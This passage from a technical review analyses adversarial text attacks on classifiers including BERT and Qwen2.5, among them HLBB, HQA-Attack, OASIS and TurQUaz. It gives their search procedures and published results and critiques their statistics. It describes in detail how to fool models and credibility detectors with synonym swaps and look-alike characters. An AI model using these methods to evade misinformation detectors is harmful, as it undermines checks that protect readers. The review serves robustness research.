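Liu and colleagues also asked people to judge the validity and naturalness of altered MR texts that had fooled BERT. For naturalness, a score of 3 meant "not sure" and 4 meant that the text seemed more like human writing.

| Attack | Valid texts | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|
| GADe | 62.96% | 2.96 |
| swarm | 66.67% | 3.18 |
| HydraText | 77.78% | 3.59 |

HydraText had the best results, but over a fifth of its judged texts were not valid adversarial examples. Multiplying its 86% success rate on MR by its validity rate gives about 67% genuine successes. Some of the invalid texts may have been ambiguous even before the attack.

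The lead over the swarm is also uncertain. All three percentages are multiples of 1/27, which suggests a small sample. With 27 texts per attack, the lead would be three texts.

The published examples include some good substitutions. In one MR review, HydraText changes "solid performance" to "dependable performance", while the swarm produces "much performance". In another, "terrific date movie" becomes "glamorous date movie", which still sounds positive but means something else.

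A third example shows a drawback of ranking the number of changes above similarity. In the original text, an actor is good at playing a gangster, but the film is "certainly not number 1". HydraText changes two words, "good" to "skillful" and "certainly" to "surely", and the sentence still makes sense. The swarm changes only one word, but the result, "variable 1" instead of "number 1", is nonsense. If both texts were available to HydraText, its dominance order would make it keep only the swarm's version, because that version has fewer changes.

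Two later studies could have independently checked HydraText but did not include it. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) tested nine word-based attacks with human readers, including the swarm attack, TextFooler and PWWS. *HQA-Attack* compared its label-only attack with three others, one of them a genetic attack.

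## Attacks that see only the predicted label, from Maheshwary et al. to OASIS

The 2018 genetic attack picks parents by the probability that the victim model assigns to the target label. If the model returns only a label, all failed texts score the same and the algorithm cannot choose between them. *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi, 2020) therefore first finds any misclassified text, however badly altered, and then uses a genetic algorithm to bring it closer to the original while keeping the label wrong. Fitness in this second stage is similarity to the original, which the attacker can calculate without the victim, so queries are needed only to check that the label is still wrong.

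Later papers call this attack HLBB, HLGA or, in the tests of HydraText, GADe.

### A random start and a first clean-up

HLBB randomly selects 30% of the words and replaces them one by one with random synonyms until the label flips. The synonyms come from the 50 nearest counter-fitted neighbours with the same part of speech. If the label hasn't flipped after all the replacements, the attack fails because it has no adversarial text to improve.

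A random start of this kind seldom fails. *HQA-Attack* reports that it reduces BERT's accuracy to 1.0% on MR and 0.1% on IMDB. Its version must change more than the published 30% of words, however, because its starting texts against a convolutional network have 31% to 43% of their words changed, depending on the dataset. The high success rates of these attacks are therefore mostly due to the random start. Almost any classifier makes a mistake when a third of the words are replaced with loose synonyms, and the hard part is turning the result into a text that a reader would accept.

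In the clean-up, the attack first restores each changed word on its own to find which restorations keep the label wrong. It ranks these by how similar the resulting text is to the original, then applies them cumulatively in that order until the next one would bring back the correct label.

Suppose the ranking is W, X, Y. The attack restores W, finds that also restoring X would correct the label, and stops. It never tries Y, even if restoring both W and Y would leave the label wrong.

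### A genetic algorithm that climbs towards the original

The genetic stage changes only the positions that still contain substitutes. Its mutation first restores the original word at one of these positions. If the label is still wrong, the original word stays. Otherwise, the attack tries every synonym of the original word and keeps the misclassified text with the highest similarity, if it is at least as similar as before.

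The first population contains one mutated text for each of these positions. Each generation then has four steps:

1. The attack copies the member most similar to the original into the next generation.
2. It draws one pair of parents, with chances based on a softmax of their similarity scores.
3. It crosses this pair 29 times, taking each word at random from one parent or the other, and discards children that are correctly classified or less similar than the best member.
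4. It mutates each remaining child at one random position, unless that position already has its original word.

The search runs for at most 100 generations and mutates each position at most 25 times. Every replacement comes from the original word's list of synonyms, so a word can't drift from synonym to synonym as it could in the 2018 attack.

But the search can never replace a word that the random start did not change. If the best attack on a text needs two particular words and the random start included only one of them, HLBB won't find it. Guo and colleagues keep this restriction in their attack, LBA, arguing that a search over all words would be too large to cover and that the starting positions have already helped to fool the victim. HydraText avoids the restriction because it can add new substitutions throughout its search.

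The population is also less varied than its size suggests. Two members of the first population differ in at most two positions, so 29 crossovers between them produce at most four different texts. Selection only slightly favours the better members, since a text with a similarity of 0.90 is 1.22 times as likely to become a parent as one with a similarity of 0.70.

A mutation can take 51 queries, one for the original word and 50 for the synonyms. If all 29 children need the full list, a generation uses about 1,500 queries, more than the 1,000 that several later studies allow for a whole attack.

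### What the genetic stage adds

Maheshwary and colleagues tested the clean-up and the genetic stage separately against BERT. The table shows the share of words changed and then the similarity to the original text.

| Stages after the random start | IMDB | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 20.1%, 0.60 | 24.3%, 0.57 | 34.6%, 0.22 |
| clean-up only | 6.0%, 0.80 | 9.7%, 0.74 | 21.0%, 0.26 |
| genetic stage only | 4.2%, 0.81 | 7.2%, 0.74 | 18.0%, 0.37 |
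| both | 3.1%, 0.89 | 6.7%, 0.80 | 16.7%, 0.45 |

They report that adding the genetic stage to the clean-up cuts the share of changed words by 4.4 percentage points and raises similarity by 0.16. The averages over the three datasets in the table are smaller, at 3.4 points and 0.11, so the reported figures may include other datasets.

Most of the improvement comes from undoing changes. On IMDB, the clean-up alone lowers the share of changed words by 14.1 points, out of a total drop of 17. The genetic stage can work without the clean-up because its mutation also restores words, but Maheshwary and colleagues found that the search then took at least five times as long.

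The experiment doesn't show that a population is necessary, because Maheshwary and colleagues didn't compare their method with a search that repeatedly applies the same mutation to a single text. Such a search would also restore words and find closer synonyms.

### Better numbers than a score-based attack

HLBB appeared to beat TextFooler, which sees the victim's probabilities. These are the results against BERT.

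| Dataset | TextFooler: accuracy under attack | TextFooler: words changed | HLBB: accuracy under attack | HLBB: words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 11.5% | 16.7% | 7.4% | 10.7% |
| IMDB | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1.1% | 3.1% |
| SNLI | 4.0% | 18.5% | 5.2% | 16.7% |

The comparison favours HLBB in two ways. TextFooler rejects texts below a minimum similarity, whereas HLBB maximises similarity but sets no minimum, and its average similarity on SNLI is only 0.45. Maheshwary and colleagues also set no common query limit and report no query counts. TextFooler stops at its first success, while HLBB keeps using queries to improve a text that already fools the victim.

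One of their published SNLI examples isn't a valid attack. The premise says that larger ski resorts are 90 minutes away, and HLBB changes "ski resorts" to "skating resorts" in the hypothesis. BERT's prediction changes from "entailment" to "neutral", which is the correct label for the altered pair.

Their human readers nevertheless gave 96% of the altered IMDB texts and 92% of the altered SNLI texts their original label. Later studies found lower rates for the same attack. *HQA-Attack* reports 84.4% on IMDB and 82.6% on MR, though a query limit may have left the altered texts it tested less polished.

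The altered IMDB reviews hardly transferred to other models. A convolutional network was 85.0% accurate on reviews that fooled BERT, compared with 89.2% on unaltered reviews. The search moves each text back until it only just fools the victim, so poor transfer is to be expected. The SNLI texts transferred much better, reducing one other model's accuracy from 86.0% to 53.0%. Some of that drop may come from changes like "skating", which alter the correct answer and so can lower any model's measured accuracy.

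### Successors with smaller query budgets

Ye, Miao and colleagues argued in 2022 that keeping a population of texts wastes queries because the same operations are repeated on many of them. *TextHoaxer* instead keeps one misclassified text and represents its changes as a matrix of differences between word vectors. The attack shifts this matrix in a random direction, maps the result back to words and checks whether the new text is more similar to the original than the current one is. It then moves the matrix in that direction if similarity rose, or in the opposite direction if it fell. A penalty pulls small changes back to zero.

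This gradient method estimates the gradient of similarity rather than of the victim's loss. As in HLBB, it uses the victim only to check labels.

With 1,000 queries against BERT on MR, TextHoaxer changed 11.9% of the words and HLBB changed 14.5%. Ye, Miao and colleagues also ran four score-based attacks from the same starting texts, with access only to labels. One of these, TextFooler, changed 16.3%, so HLBB's genetic search did better than deletion scoring when only labels were available. The advantage was small on AG News, where HLBB changed 17.8% and TextBugger, which also uses deletion scores, changed 17.9%.

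People barely noticed these differences. When they ranked the texts from all six attacks by similarity to the original, TextHoaxer and HLBB tied for the best average rank at 3.39, and the worst attack averaged 3.67. Random ranking would give each attack an average of about 3.5.

*TextHacker* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reintroduces word importance without needing probabilities. Deleting a word from the original text rarely changes the label, but changing a word in a text that only just fools the victim often changes the label back. The attack uses these reversals to learn which words matter.

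Their attack gives every candidate word at every position a weight that starts at zero. If a swap leaves the label wrong, the new word gains 0.5 and the old word loses 1, which lowers the position's total and makes the search more likely to change that position. If the swap restores the correct label, the signs are reversed. The attack then combines local search with a crossover that favours words with high weights, using a population of four texts.

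With four synonyms per word and 2,000 queries, TextHacker succeeded on 81.5% of IMDB reviews against BERT and changed 3.4% of the words. HLBB succeeded on 77.0% and changed 4.8%. But HLBB's texts were more similar to the originals, at 0.849 compared with 0.823, because HLBB optimises similarity, while TextHacker optimises only the number of changed words.

Removing the learned weights raised TextHacker's share of changed words from 3.4% to 6.2%. Replacing its crossover with HLBB's raised it only to 3.7%, so the gain came mainly from learning where to make changes. The population mattered little, since the share stayed between about 3.4% and 3.8% when Yu and colleagues tried sizes from one to ten. A size of one was worse than four, but above four each generation used too many queries.

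HQA-Attack improves the clean-up instead. It recalculates similarity after every restoration, and if restoring a word would make the victim's label correct again, it skips that word and tries the next. In the example with W, X and Y, it would restore both W and Y. For each word it can't restore, it tries five random synonyms on the victim and keeps the best misclassified text. It then uses similarity, which it can compute without querying the victim, to estimate the direction of a better synonym in embedding space.

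These are the published results for BERT with 1,000 queries, again showing the share of words changed and then similarity.

| Attack | MR | AG News | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLBB | 14.5%, 0.625 | 17.8%, 0.605 | 5.6%, 0.832 |
| TextHoaxer | 11.9%, 0.673 | 15.8%, 0.632 | 5.2%, 0.847 |
| HQA-Attack | 11.1%, 0.742 | 11.0%, 0.738 | 3.6%, 0.892 |

Restoring original words again accounts for most of the quality on long texts. Against a convolutional network on IMDB, HQA-Attack changed 3.3% of the words. It changed 3.9% when it chose synonyms at random instead of searching for better ones, and 17.2% without the restorations.

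Results from different studies are hard to compare even at the same nominal query budget. Guo and colleagues found that HLBB changed 18.8% of the words on IMDB with 1,000 queries, over three times the figure in the table. The studies may differ in how they count the queries for the random start or how they prepare the starting texts.

VIWHard chooses which words to replace without using the victim model. As Chen and colleagues describe it, the attack trains a model on a local substitute for the victim to predict which words are vulnerable. A language model supplies replacements that fit the context, and a genetic algorithm chooses among them. Liang and colleagues object that VIWHard scores words independently, so it can miss groups of words that together support the prediction.

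All these attacks change individual words and target a single model. *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (2026) argues that such attacks aren't enough against a system that first retrieves information and then draws a conclusion from it, because an altered text has to disrupt both stages.

### OASIS: evolving a sequence of attacks

By 2026 attackers could choose from many label-only methods, which succeeded on partly different texts. OASIS, which Chen and colleagues published in August 2026, uses NSGA-II to decide which attacks to run and in what order. Each member of its population is an ordered sequence of three different attacks, not an altered text.

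The attacks come from a pool of seven: HQA-Attack, VIWHard, TextHacker, TextHoaxer, LeapAttack, SSPAttack and LimeAttack. The pool doesn't include HLBB. LeapAttack estimates directions towards the decision boundary, SSPAttack undoes unnecessary changes after a random start, and LimeAttack uses a local explanation method to estimate word importance.

The first attack in a sequence receives the original text and the full budget of 1,000 queries. If it finds no text that meets the limits on changes and similarity, the next attack starts again from the original with the remaining queries. OASIS stops at the first valid result.

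The search has two objectives, a high success rate and a low modification rate among successful attacks. Chen and colleagues measured both on 100 MR texts with BERT as the victim, then applied one chosen sequence unchanged to other datasets and models.

Crossover copies the start of one parent and fills the remaining places from the other, skipping attacks already present. Suppose the parents are these:

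- HQA-Attack → TextHoaxer → SSPAttack
- VIWHard → HQA-Attack → TextHacker

If the cut comes after the first position, the child starts with HQA-Attack. It then takes VIWHard from the second parent, skips HQA-Attack, which it already has, and takes TextHacker. The result is HQA-Attack → VIWHard → TextHacker. Mutation occurs with a probability of 0.2 and either swaps two attacks or replaces one with an unused attack.

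### Picking one sequence with TOPSIS

The search ended with eleven sequences on the Pareto front. To pick one, Chen and colleagues used TOPSIS, a standard method for choosing a compromise. It combines the best values found anywhere on the front into an ideal point and the worst values into a negative ideal point. After normalising the objectives, it gives each sequence the score

closeness = d⁻ / (d⁺ + d⁻)

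where d⁺ is the distance to the ideal point and d⁻ the distance to the negative one. The highest score wins.

In this invented example, each objective is scaled so that the worst value on the front becomes 0 and the best becomes 1.

| Sequence | Success rate | Words changed | Scaled values | Closeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 60% | 6.5% | 1, 0 | 0.50 |
| Q | 56% | 5.6% | 0.8, 0.6 | 0.69 |
| R | 40% | 5.0% | 0, 1 | 0.50 |

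Q is 0.45 from the ideal point (1, 1) and 1.00 from the negative ideal point (0, 0), so its closeness is 1.00/1.45, or 0.69. P and R are each best on one objective and worst on the other, so each has a closeness of 0.50.

TOPSIS needs no explicit weights, but in this form it treats the full range of each objective as equally important. An attacker who cares much more about success than about a few extra changed words would prefer P. The TOPSIS choice also depends on the worst sequences on the front, because they set the scale.

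On the real front, TOPSIS chose HQA-Attack → VIWHard → TextHacker.

### Was a genetic algorithm needed?

There are only 7 × 6 × 5 = 210 sequences of three different attacks, though Chen and colleagues say that testing every sequence would be impractical. Their search had a population of 30 and ran for 10 generations, which allows about 300 evaluations, not counting the first population. Testing all 210 sequences would have taken fewer evaluations than a full run without stored results, and it would have found the exact Pareto front on those 100 texts.

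All these tests ran on a local copy of BERT, so they used no queries to the eventual victim models. A search method would be easier to justify with a larger pool of attacks. Ten attacks, for instance, can form 30,240 sequences of five without repeats.

Using only 100 test texts is a more serious limitation. At that sample size, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about five percentage points, so small differences between sequences may be due to chance. Testing fewer sequences on more texts might have been a better use of the same computation.

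### Results under 1,000 queries

Chen and colleagues tested OASIS on five victim models and four datasets. It had a higher success rate than any individual attack in all 20 combinations, but the gain varied widely. This selection compares OASIS with the best individual attack in each case.

| Victim and dataset | OASIS | Best single attack |
|---|---|---|
| WordCNN, SST-2 | 52.3% | 36.5% |
| WordLSTM, AG News | 42.5% | 42.2% |
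| DistilBERT, Yahoo | 61.2% | 55.6% |
| Qwen2.5 without fine-tuning, AG News | 60.4% | 53.6% |
| fine-tuned Qwen2.5, Yahoo | 56.5% | 55.8% |

The 15.8-point gain on SST-2 is the largest of the 20. The median is 3.3 points, and eight are below two points. Even on SST-2 with WordCNN, a hand-built combination that runs TextFooler after another attack reached 48.2%.

The stronger argument for a sequence, however, is that an attacker doesn't know in advance which single attack will be best. HQA-Attack was the best single attack in all four tests on fine-tuned Qwen2.5, but it succeeded on only 16% to 19% of texts when the model was not fine-tuned. OASIS succeeded on 40% to 60% of texts in that setting because it could also use VIWHard.

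The narrow gain of 0.7 points on Yahoo with fine-tuned Qwen2.5 is doubtful. HQA-Attack runs first in the OASIS sequence with the full budget, so OASIS should return the same successful texts as HQA-Attack alone. HQA-Attack alone succeeds on 55.8% of texts and changes 2.4% of their words on average. Even if every additional success changed the maximum of 10%, the OASIS average would be about 2.5%, but the published figure is 4.4%. The AG News figures for the same victim have the same problem. The single attacks may have run under different conditions, in which case the true gain could be larger or smaller.

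### Sequences that do worse than their members

Chen and colleagues compared OASIS with reduced versions and simpler sequences on fine-tuned Qwen2.5. The table gives success rates.

| How they chose the sequence | Sequence | SST-2 | Yahoo |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASIS | HQA-Attack → VIWHard → TextHacker | 42.0% | 56.5% |
| success rate as the only objective | VIWHard → HQA-Attack → TextHoaxer | 40.8% | 27.3% |
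| random search instead of NSGA-II | VIWHard → TextHoaxer → SSPAttack | 41.2% | 28.1% |
| average of ten random front members instead of TOPSIS | several | 37.1% | 38.8% |
| three best single attacks | HQA-Attack → TextHoaxer → SSPAttack | 40.1% | 49.5% |
| random choice | SSPAttack → LimeAttack → VIWHard | 34.5% | 42.6% |

They conclude that every component of OASIS helps. On SST-2, though, replacing NSGA-II with random search lowers the result by less than a point. The large losses occur on Yahoo, where three of the sequences do worse than one of the attacks they contain. HQA-Attack reached 55.8% alone, but the sequence that runs it after VIWHard reached 27.3%. TextHoaxer reached 36.3% alone and 28.1% when run after VIWHard.

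The shared budget probably explains the results of the two sequences that start with VIWHard. Yahoo texts average 151 words, and if VIWHard uses most of the 1,000 queries on a text, the next attack has too few left. VIWHard alone succeeded on 20.7% of the texts, so the two later attacks added only about seven points in each sequence. On the short SST-2 sentences, where an attack needs fewer queries, the same two sequences did better than any of their attacks alone.

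If so, the Yahoo results are weak evidence that the second objective or NSGA-II helps. Chen and colleagues chose all the sequences on MR, whose texts average 18 words, and it is hard to detect on such short texts that an attack will exhaust the budget on long ones. Searching on texts of mixed length, or reserving part of the budget for each attack, might have prevented the problem without a better search method.

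The sequence of the three best single attacks also did worse than one of its members. It reached 49.5%, over six points below the 55.8% published for HQA-Attack alone. The query budget can't explain this gap, because HQA-Attack runs first in the sequence with all 1,000 queries. The gap is further reason to doubt the 55.8%.

The TOPSIS comparison is also weak. The front has eleven sequences, so an average over ten different ones covers nearly all of it, including those that have low modification rates because they succeed only on easy texts. Any sensible compromise should beat that average.

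Chen and colleagues report no human ratings, and one of the successful attacks they print begins "coldly are now two signs that". The sentence is ungrammatical, but OASIS counted it as a valid attack because it met the limits on changed words and similarity.

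## Random word choice in later genetic attacks: credibility, explanations and GAversary

The 2018 attack drew words at random but favoured those with many neighbours. Three later genetic attacks drop this weighting. One, a 2024 competition entry, attacks misinformation detectors. Another tries to change the explanation of a prediction without changing the label, and GAversary attacks sentiment and news classifiers.

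### A 1,000-point penalty for failure

CLEF, a European conference that runs shared tasks on text analysis, held a competition in 2024 for attacks on credibility classifiers. Six teams altered texts from five datasets, which covered biased news, propaganda, fact checking, rumours and COVID-19 misinformation. The victims were a recurrent network, BERT, and a RoBERTa model that the organisers had trained on adversarial examples. Przybyła, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6*, give the formula for the BODEGA score, which ranked the entries:

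label changed (1 or 0) × similarity of meaning × similarity of spelling

Both similarities lie between 0 and 1, so a text that doesn't change the label scores zero however close it is to the original.

*TurQUaz at CheckThat! 2024* (Demirok, Mergen and colleagues, 2024) describes the genetic entry, which alters characters within words instead of substituting other words. It either replaces letters with look-alike characters that have a different encoding or inserts a space, as in "langu age". People can usually still read the word, but the classifier receives unfamiliar tokens.

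The genetic algorithm decides which words to damage. It builds 20 altered texts by changing each word of the original with a probability of 0.1. In each generation it keeps the better half, joins pairs of parents at a random cut, and again changes each word with a probability of 0.1. It stops at the first changed label or after 10 generations. A text's fitness, which the search minimises, is

- the number of changes, if the label has changed
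- the number of changes plus 1,000, if it hasn't

Every failure therefore scores at least 1,000, and every success with fewer than 1,000 changes scores less. A success with 40 changes scores 40, which is better than the 1,001 scored by a failure with one change. If the penalty were only 20, the failure would score 21 and rank ahead of the success. A large enough penalty thus gives the same priorities as HydraText, with the label first and the number of changes second.

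The search hardly benefits from this, because it stops at its first success. Nearly all its comparisons are between two failures, and the fitness function gives a better score to the one with fewer changes. A failure with one change scores 1,001 and a failure with eight scores 1,008, although the second is probably closer to fooling the classifier. Selection therefore moves the population back towards the original text, against the effect of mutation. Label-only HydraText avoids this by keeping a failed text for each number of changes. The competition's victims also returned scores, so the attack could have ranked its failures by the victim's confidence.

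The table compares the attacks' BODEGA scores against BERT, with the average number of queries in brackets. BERT-ATTACK ranks words by masking them and takes replacements from BERT. The scores for the 2018 attack come from *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (2023), which introduced BODEGA.

| Dataset | 2018 genetic attack | BERT-ATTACK | TurQUaz |
|---|---|---|---|
| biased news | 0.40 (2,714) | 0.60 (648) | 0.46 (224) |
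| propaganda | 0.50 (962) | 0.43 (80) | 0.46 (255) |
| fact checking | 0.52 (1,215) | 0.53 (147) | 0.74 (71) |
| rumours | 0.20 (4,425) | 0.18 (774) | 0.22 (418) |

TurQUaz scored higher than the 2018 attack on three of the four datasets and used between 4 and 17 times fewer queries. But the two attacks make different kinds of edits, so we can learn little from the comparison about how either chooses words. TurQUaz's ten generations of 20 texts plus the first population make 220 texts, yet it averaged 471 queries against RoBERTa on propaganda. The program must query some texts repeatedly or differ from the published algorithm.

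Demirok and colleagues also tried choosing words more deliberately. They asked the language model Llama 3 for the two most important words in each fact-checking text and put look-alike characters into them. This changed BERT's label for 3% of the texts, while the genetic algorithm with the same kind of edit changed it for 97%. However, the Llama 3 attack made one attempt and altered only two words, which is evidently too few however they are chosen, while the genetic algorithm could alter any number of words and averaged 80 queries.

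### Successes that readers accept

TurQUaz came third with an average BODEGA score of 0.486, and the winner, OpenFact, scored 0.746. *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (Lewoniewski, Stolarski and colleagues, 2024) describes a mixture of attacks. One of them ranks words by trying replacements on the victim model, much as PWWS does, and uses a genetic algorithm only on texts where the ranked attack fails.

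The organisers then had annotators judge 100 successful texts per team, all from attacks on RoBERTa in the fact-checking task. Ranking the teams by their success rate multiplied by the share of texts that kept their meaning gives a very different order from the leaderboard.

| Team | Main edits | Label changed | Meaning kept | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMU_NLP | look-alike characters, word swaps | 68% | 96% | 65% |
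| TurQUaz | look-alike characters, split words | 100% | 62% | 62% |
| SINAI | look-alike characters | 50% | 99% | 50% |
| Palöri | word swaps | 100% | 14% | 14% |
| OpenFact | word swaps, insertions and merges | 100% | 11% | 11% |
| TextTrojaners | word swaps and removals | 100% | 7% | 7% |

Fact checking is an especially hard test for word swaps, because changing a year or a place name can make a true claim false. Przybyła and colleagues found such changes in OpenFact's texts. OpenFact had used CLARE on this dataset, an attack that fills gaps with a language model's suggestions, so the 11% doesn't measure how well OpenFact's ranked attack or its genetic fallback works.

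TurQUaz's 62% likewise reflects its edits more than its search. Przybyła and colleagues attribute its losses largely to the inserted spaces, which left some texts unreadable. Strange letters may also make readers distrust a message, though the annotators weren't asked about this. A filter that maps look-alike characters back to ordinary ones would presumably undo many of the attacks.

### Changing the explanation but not the label

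Burger and Walter attack LIME, which explains a prediction by deleting random words from the text many times, recording the classifier's output each time, and fitting a simple model to the results. The simple model's weights rank the words by importance. If a harmless rewording changes this ranking, nobody should rely on it to check, say, an automated diagnosis.

The attack looks for an altered text whose explanation has a similarity to the original explanation below a chosen threshold. (The published formula asks for a similarity above the threshold, which the unaltered text would satisfy, so the sign must be a misprint.) The altered text also has to meet four constraints:

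- The classifier gives it the same label as the original.
- Its meaning stays above a similarity limit.
- The number of changed words stays below a fixed share of the text.
- The top few words of the original explanation still appear in the new one.

Without the last constraint, the attack could simply replace the most important word, which would then disappear from the list. Burger and Walter generally check the meaning only after the search, to save computation.

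Their genetic algorithm has a population of 10 and runs for 10 generations, dropping the worse half each time. Mutation picks an arbitrary position, tests replacements there and keeps one if it beats the best candidate so far. The published steps repeat this "until exhaustion or success". Taken literally, this instruction means a single mutation can go through every position, in which case chance decides only the order. The baseline, a greedy search, orders positions by deletion scores.

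Burger and Walter used nine measures of similarity between explanations. Rank-biased overlap and the weighted measures give more influence to important words, while the plain Jaccard index only counts shared words. Burger and Walter also used four similarity thresholds, from 30% to 60%. A lower threshold is harder to reach because the explanations must differ more. They took 20 texts from each of two datasets, one of tweets averaging 11 words and one of symptom descriptions averaging 29.

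| Measure and threshold | Tweets: genetic | Tweets: greedy | Symptoms: genetic | Symptoms: greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rank-biased overlap (0.5), 30% | 24% | 15% | 45% | 9% |
| weighted Spearman, 30% | 24% | 0% | 35% | 4% |
| weighted Kendall, 30% | 53% | 65% | 65% | 30% |
| Jaccard, 40% | 12% | 20% | 50% | 65% |

Over all 72 combinations of dataset, measure and threshold, the genetic algorithm succeeded more often than the greedy search in 40, equally often in 18 and less often in 14. With about 20 texts, one text changes the success rate by about five percentage points, so many of these differences are not meaningful, though a gap like 45% to 9% is unlikely to be due to chance. The two searches may also have attacked different sets of texts, since on tweets nearly all the genetic algorithm's rates are multiples of 1/17 and the greedy search's are multiples of 1/20.

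The genetic algorithm also took about 3.5 times as long per text. The greedy search ran only once, so nobody knows how well it would have done with restarts and the same amount of time. More evaluations also help by chance, because LIME is noisy. Burger, Chen and Le (2023), in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, found that changing only the number of random deletions lowered similarity to between 82% and 84% on average for these two datasets. Noise of that size wouldn't reach a 60% threshold alone, but a search that computes more explanations has more chances for noise to push a near miss below the threshold.

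Burger and Walter looked for the fewest changes that would disturb an explanation. On the symptom descriptions, under weighted Spearman at 30%, the easiest text needed three changes with the genetic algorithm and seven with the greedy search. These figures are minimums over the whole dataset, though, so each depends on one text. The average successful attack changed 14% of the words with the genetic algorithm and 15% with the greedy search.

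Some of the published one-word attacks differ clearly in quality. In a patient's description of a rash, the greedy search replaced "knees" with "hips", which changes the rash's location. The genetic algorithm replaced "covered" with "encompassed" in the same text, which is clumsy but preserves the meaning. In another text, the greedy search made the better change, from "good job" to "nice job", while the genetic algorithm changed "hit" to "strike".

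### Whether a word's effect on the label is the right guide

The label has to stay the same here, so a word's effect on the label is the wrong objective. Replacing a word that strongly affects the prediction risks changing the label. Burger and colleagues make this point when they exclude the most important words from their 2023 attack, XAIFooler, which is the source of the greedy baseline.

They still order the remaining words by deletion score, and the order helps. They measured how many places the top words moved in the explanation, averaged over all their datasets and models.

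| Order of words | Choice of replacement | Places moved | Similarity to original | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| random | random | 3.51 | 0.85 | 259 |
| random | greedy | 4.63 | 0.91 | 123 |
| by deletion score | greedy | 6.11 | 0.89 | 157 |

The last two rows differ only in the order in which words are attacked. Random order was clearly worse at changing the explanation, but the texts it produced were slightly closer to the originals and more fluent. Burger and colleagues say they sort words in descending order of effect, but also that they prioritize less important words, so it's unclear which end of the ranking XAIFooler starts from.

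It makes sense that deletion scores carry some information, since both they and the word weights in a LIME explanation come from the classifier's output on texts with words deleted. Deletion scores also take far fewer queries, only 29 for a 29-word symptom description. One LIME explanation of such a text took 2,500 queries in the 2023 study, so testing a single replacement at each position would take 72,500.

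Both searches sensibly choose replacements by the measured change in the explanation, with the label as a constraint. These tests take a lot of computation, and deletion scores are a rough way to decide which words to test first. The 2025 study can't show that random positions are better, because it changed the order in which words were tried and introduced a population at the same time. The 2023 experiment changed only the order, and ranking the words gave better results.

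### GAversary

GAversary, the attack by Singh and colleagues that supplied the "green grapes" example, uses lists of changes and uniform crossover. It draws words uniformly at random to avoid local optima. It builds the first population by mutating the unaltered text five times for each member.

Mutation works as follows:

1. It draws a word uniformly from the text, leaving out stop words.
2. It hides the word and takes up to four words on each side as context.
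3. It estimates an embedding for the gap and collects the nearest words in the counter-fitted GloVe vectors.
4. It inserts the one that moves the victim's output furthest towards a wrong label, given the replacements already in the text.

The first step is pure exploration, and the last is exploitation because it relies on the victim model's output. Like the 2018 attack, GAversary therefore chooses the position at random but not the replacement. It differs by using context in steps 2 and 3, whereas the 2018 attack starts from neighbours of the word itself.

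Singh and colleagues compared GAversary with two attacks that rank words, BAE and A2T. BAE ranks words by the effect of deleting them and takes replacements from BERT, while A2T ranks them by gradient. The table shows the victim model's accuracy.

| Dataset and victim | No attack | A2T | BAE | GAversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR, WordCNN | 76.8% | 44.3% | 27.6% | 5.8% |
| MR, WordLSTM | 77.9% | 38.6% | 25.0% | 7.0% |
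| MR, BERT | 84.2% | 59.8% | 36.5% | 19.5% |
| AG News, WordCNN | 91.6% | 82.2% | 73.9% | 56.9% |
| AG News, WordLSTM | 91.6% | 77.5% | 73.5% | 62.1% |
| AG News, BERT | 95.1% | 82.9% | 81.6% | 73.2% |

GAversary lowers accuracy the most in all six rows. Against BERT, its success rate comes to 77% on MR and 23% on AG News, compared with 57% and 14% for BAE. But it changes more words and makes more queries. On MR with BERT, it changed 20.7% of the words and used 133 queries, compared with 13.7% and 63 for BAE. Sentence similarity was almost the same, at 0.84 and 0.85, but Chiang and Lee's experiment with random words shows that such scores mean little.

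With WordCNN as the victim, GAversary took 66 seconds on the MR test texts and BAE took 666, presumably because BAE has to run BERT to get its candidate replacements. With BERT as the victim, GAversary was about 4% slower than BAE.

### Why GAversary changes so many words

GAversary, like the 2018 attack, bases fitness only on misclassification, so texts with fewer changes get no advantage. Singh and colleagues name similarity to the original as their second aim but leave it to the mutation step. They suggest penalizing replacements in future work.

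The starting population probably matters even more. An MR text averages 20 words, so changing 20.7% of them means changing about four. If 12 of the 20 aren't stop words, five random draws hit 4.2 different words on average, or 21% of the text. On AG News, 12.3% of 43 words is about five. GAversary seems to succeed with roughly the number of changes it starts with, and the algorithm has no step that reduces that number afterwards. Starting with one change per member, as the 2018 attack does, might have closed much of the gap with BAE.

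The printed examples also raise doubts about the context step. A word that fits a gap can differ in meaning from the original, so one would expect some replacements to have unrelated or opposite meanings. But most of the examples are near-synonyms, such as "final" to "ultimate" and "unclear" to "nebulous". In one review, "figures from the real-life story" becomes "numerals from the real-life story", which takes the wrong sense of "figures", a typical mistake when looking up a word's own neighbours without regard to context. In another, "the" becomes "per", although the mutation step excludes stop words. The program may not work quite as Singh and colleagues describe it.

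The paper's settings are also inconsistent. The text gives a population of 60 and reports no improvement after 20 generations, but the settings table lists a population of 20 and up to 30 generations. The values in the text match the defaults of TextAttack's version of the 2018 attack, and a population of 20 is the default of TextAttack's general genetic algorithm, so one set may be left over from the library.

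Neither setting fits the query counts. With 20 members and 30 generations, a failed attack needs at least 600 fitness queries. Attacks on BERT with AG News fail 77% of the time, so the average should be above 460 queries, but the published figure is 218. A population of 60 for 20 generations would make the mismatch worse. Averaging over only the successful attacks could explain the mismatch, but Singh and colleagues don't say they left out the failures.

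### Missing comparisons

The lower accuracy under GAversary isn't good evidence for random word choice, because the rival attacks had constraints that GAversary lacks. According to TextAttack's documentation, BAE rejects texts below a sentence-similarity limit. A2T also has a similarity limit, caps the number of changes, and requires each replacement to match the original word's part of speech. GAversary has no constraint on similarity or part of speech. Berger and colleagues had already found that almost any search succeeds on MR without constraints. Their unconstrained genetic attack on BERT also changed half as many words as GAversary, though it used far more queries.

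Singh and colleagues recommend GAversary for security tests in which fooling the model matters more than realistic text. But if the changes alter the text's correct label, the test counts the model's correct predictions as errors. Singh and colleagues collected no human ratings that would show how often this happens.

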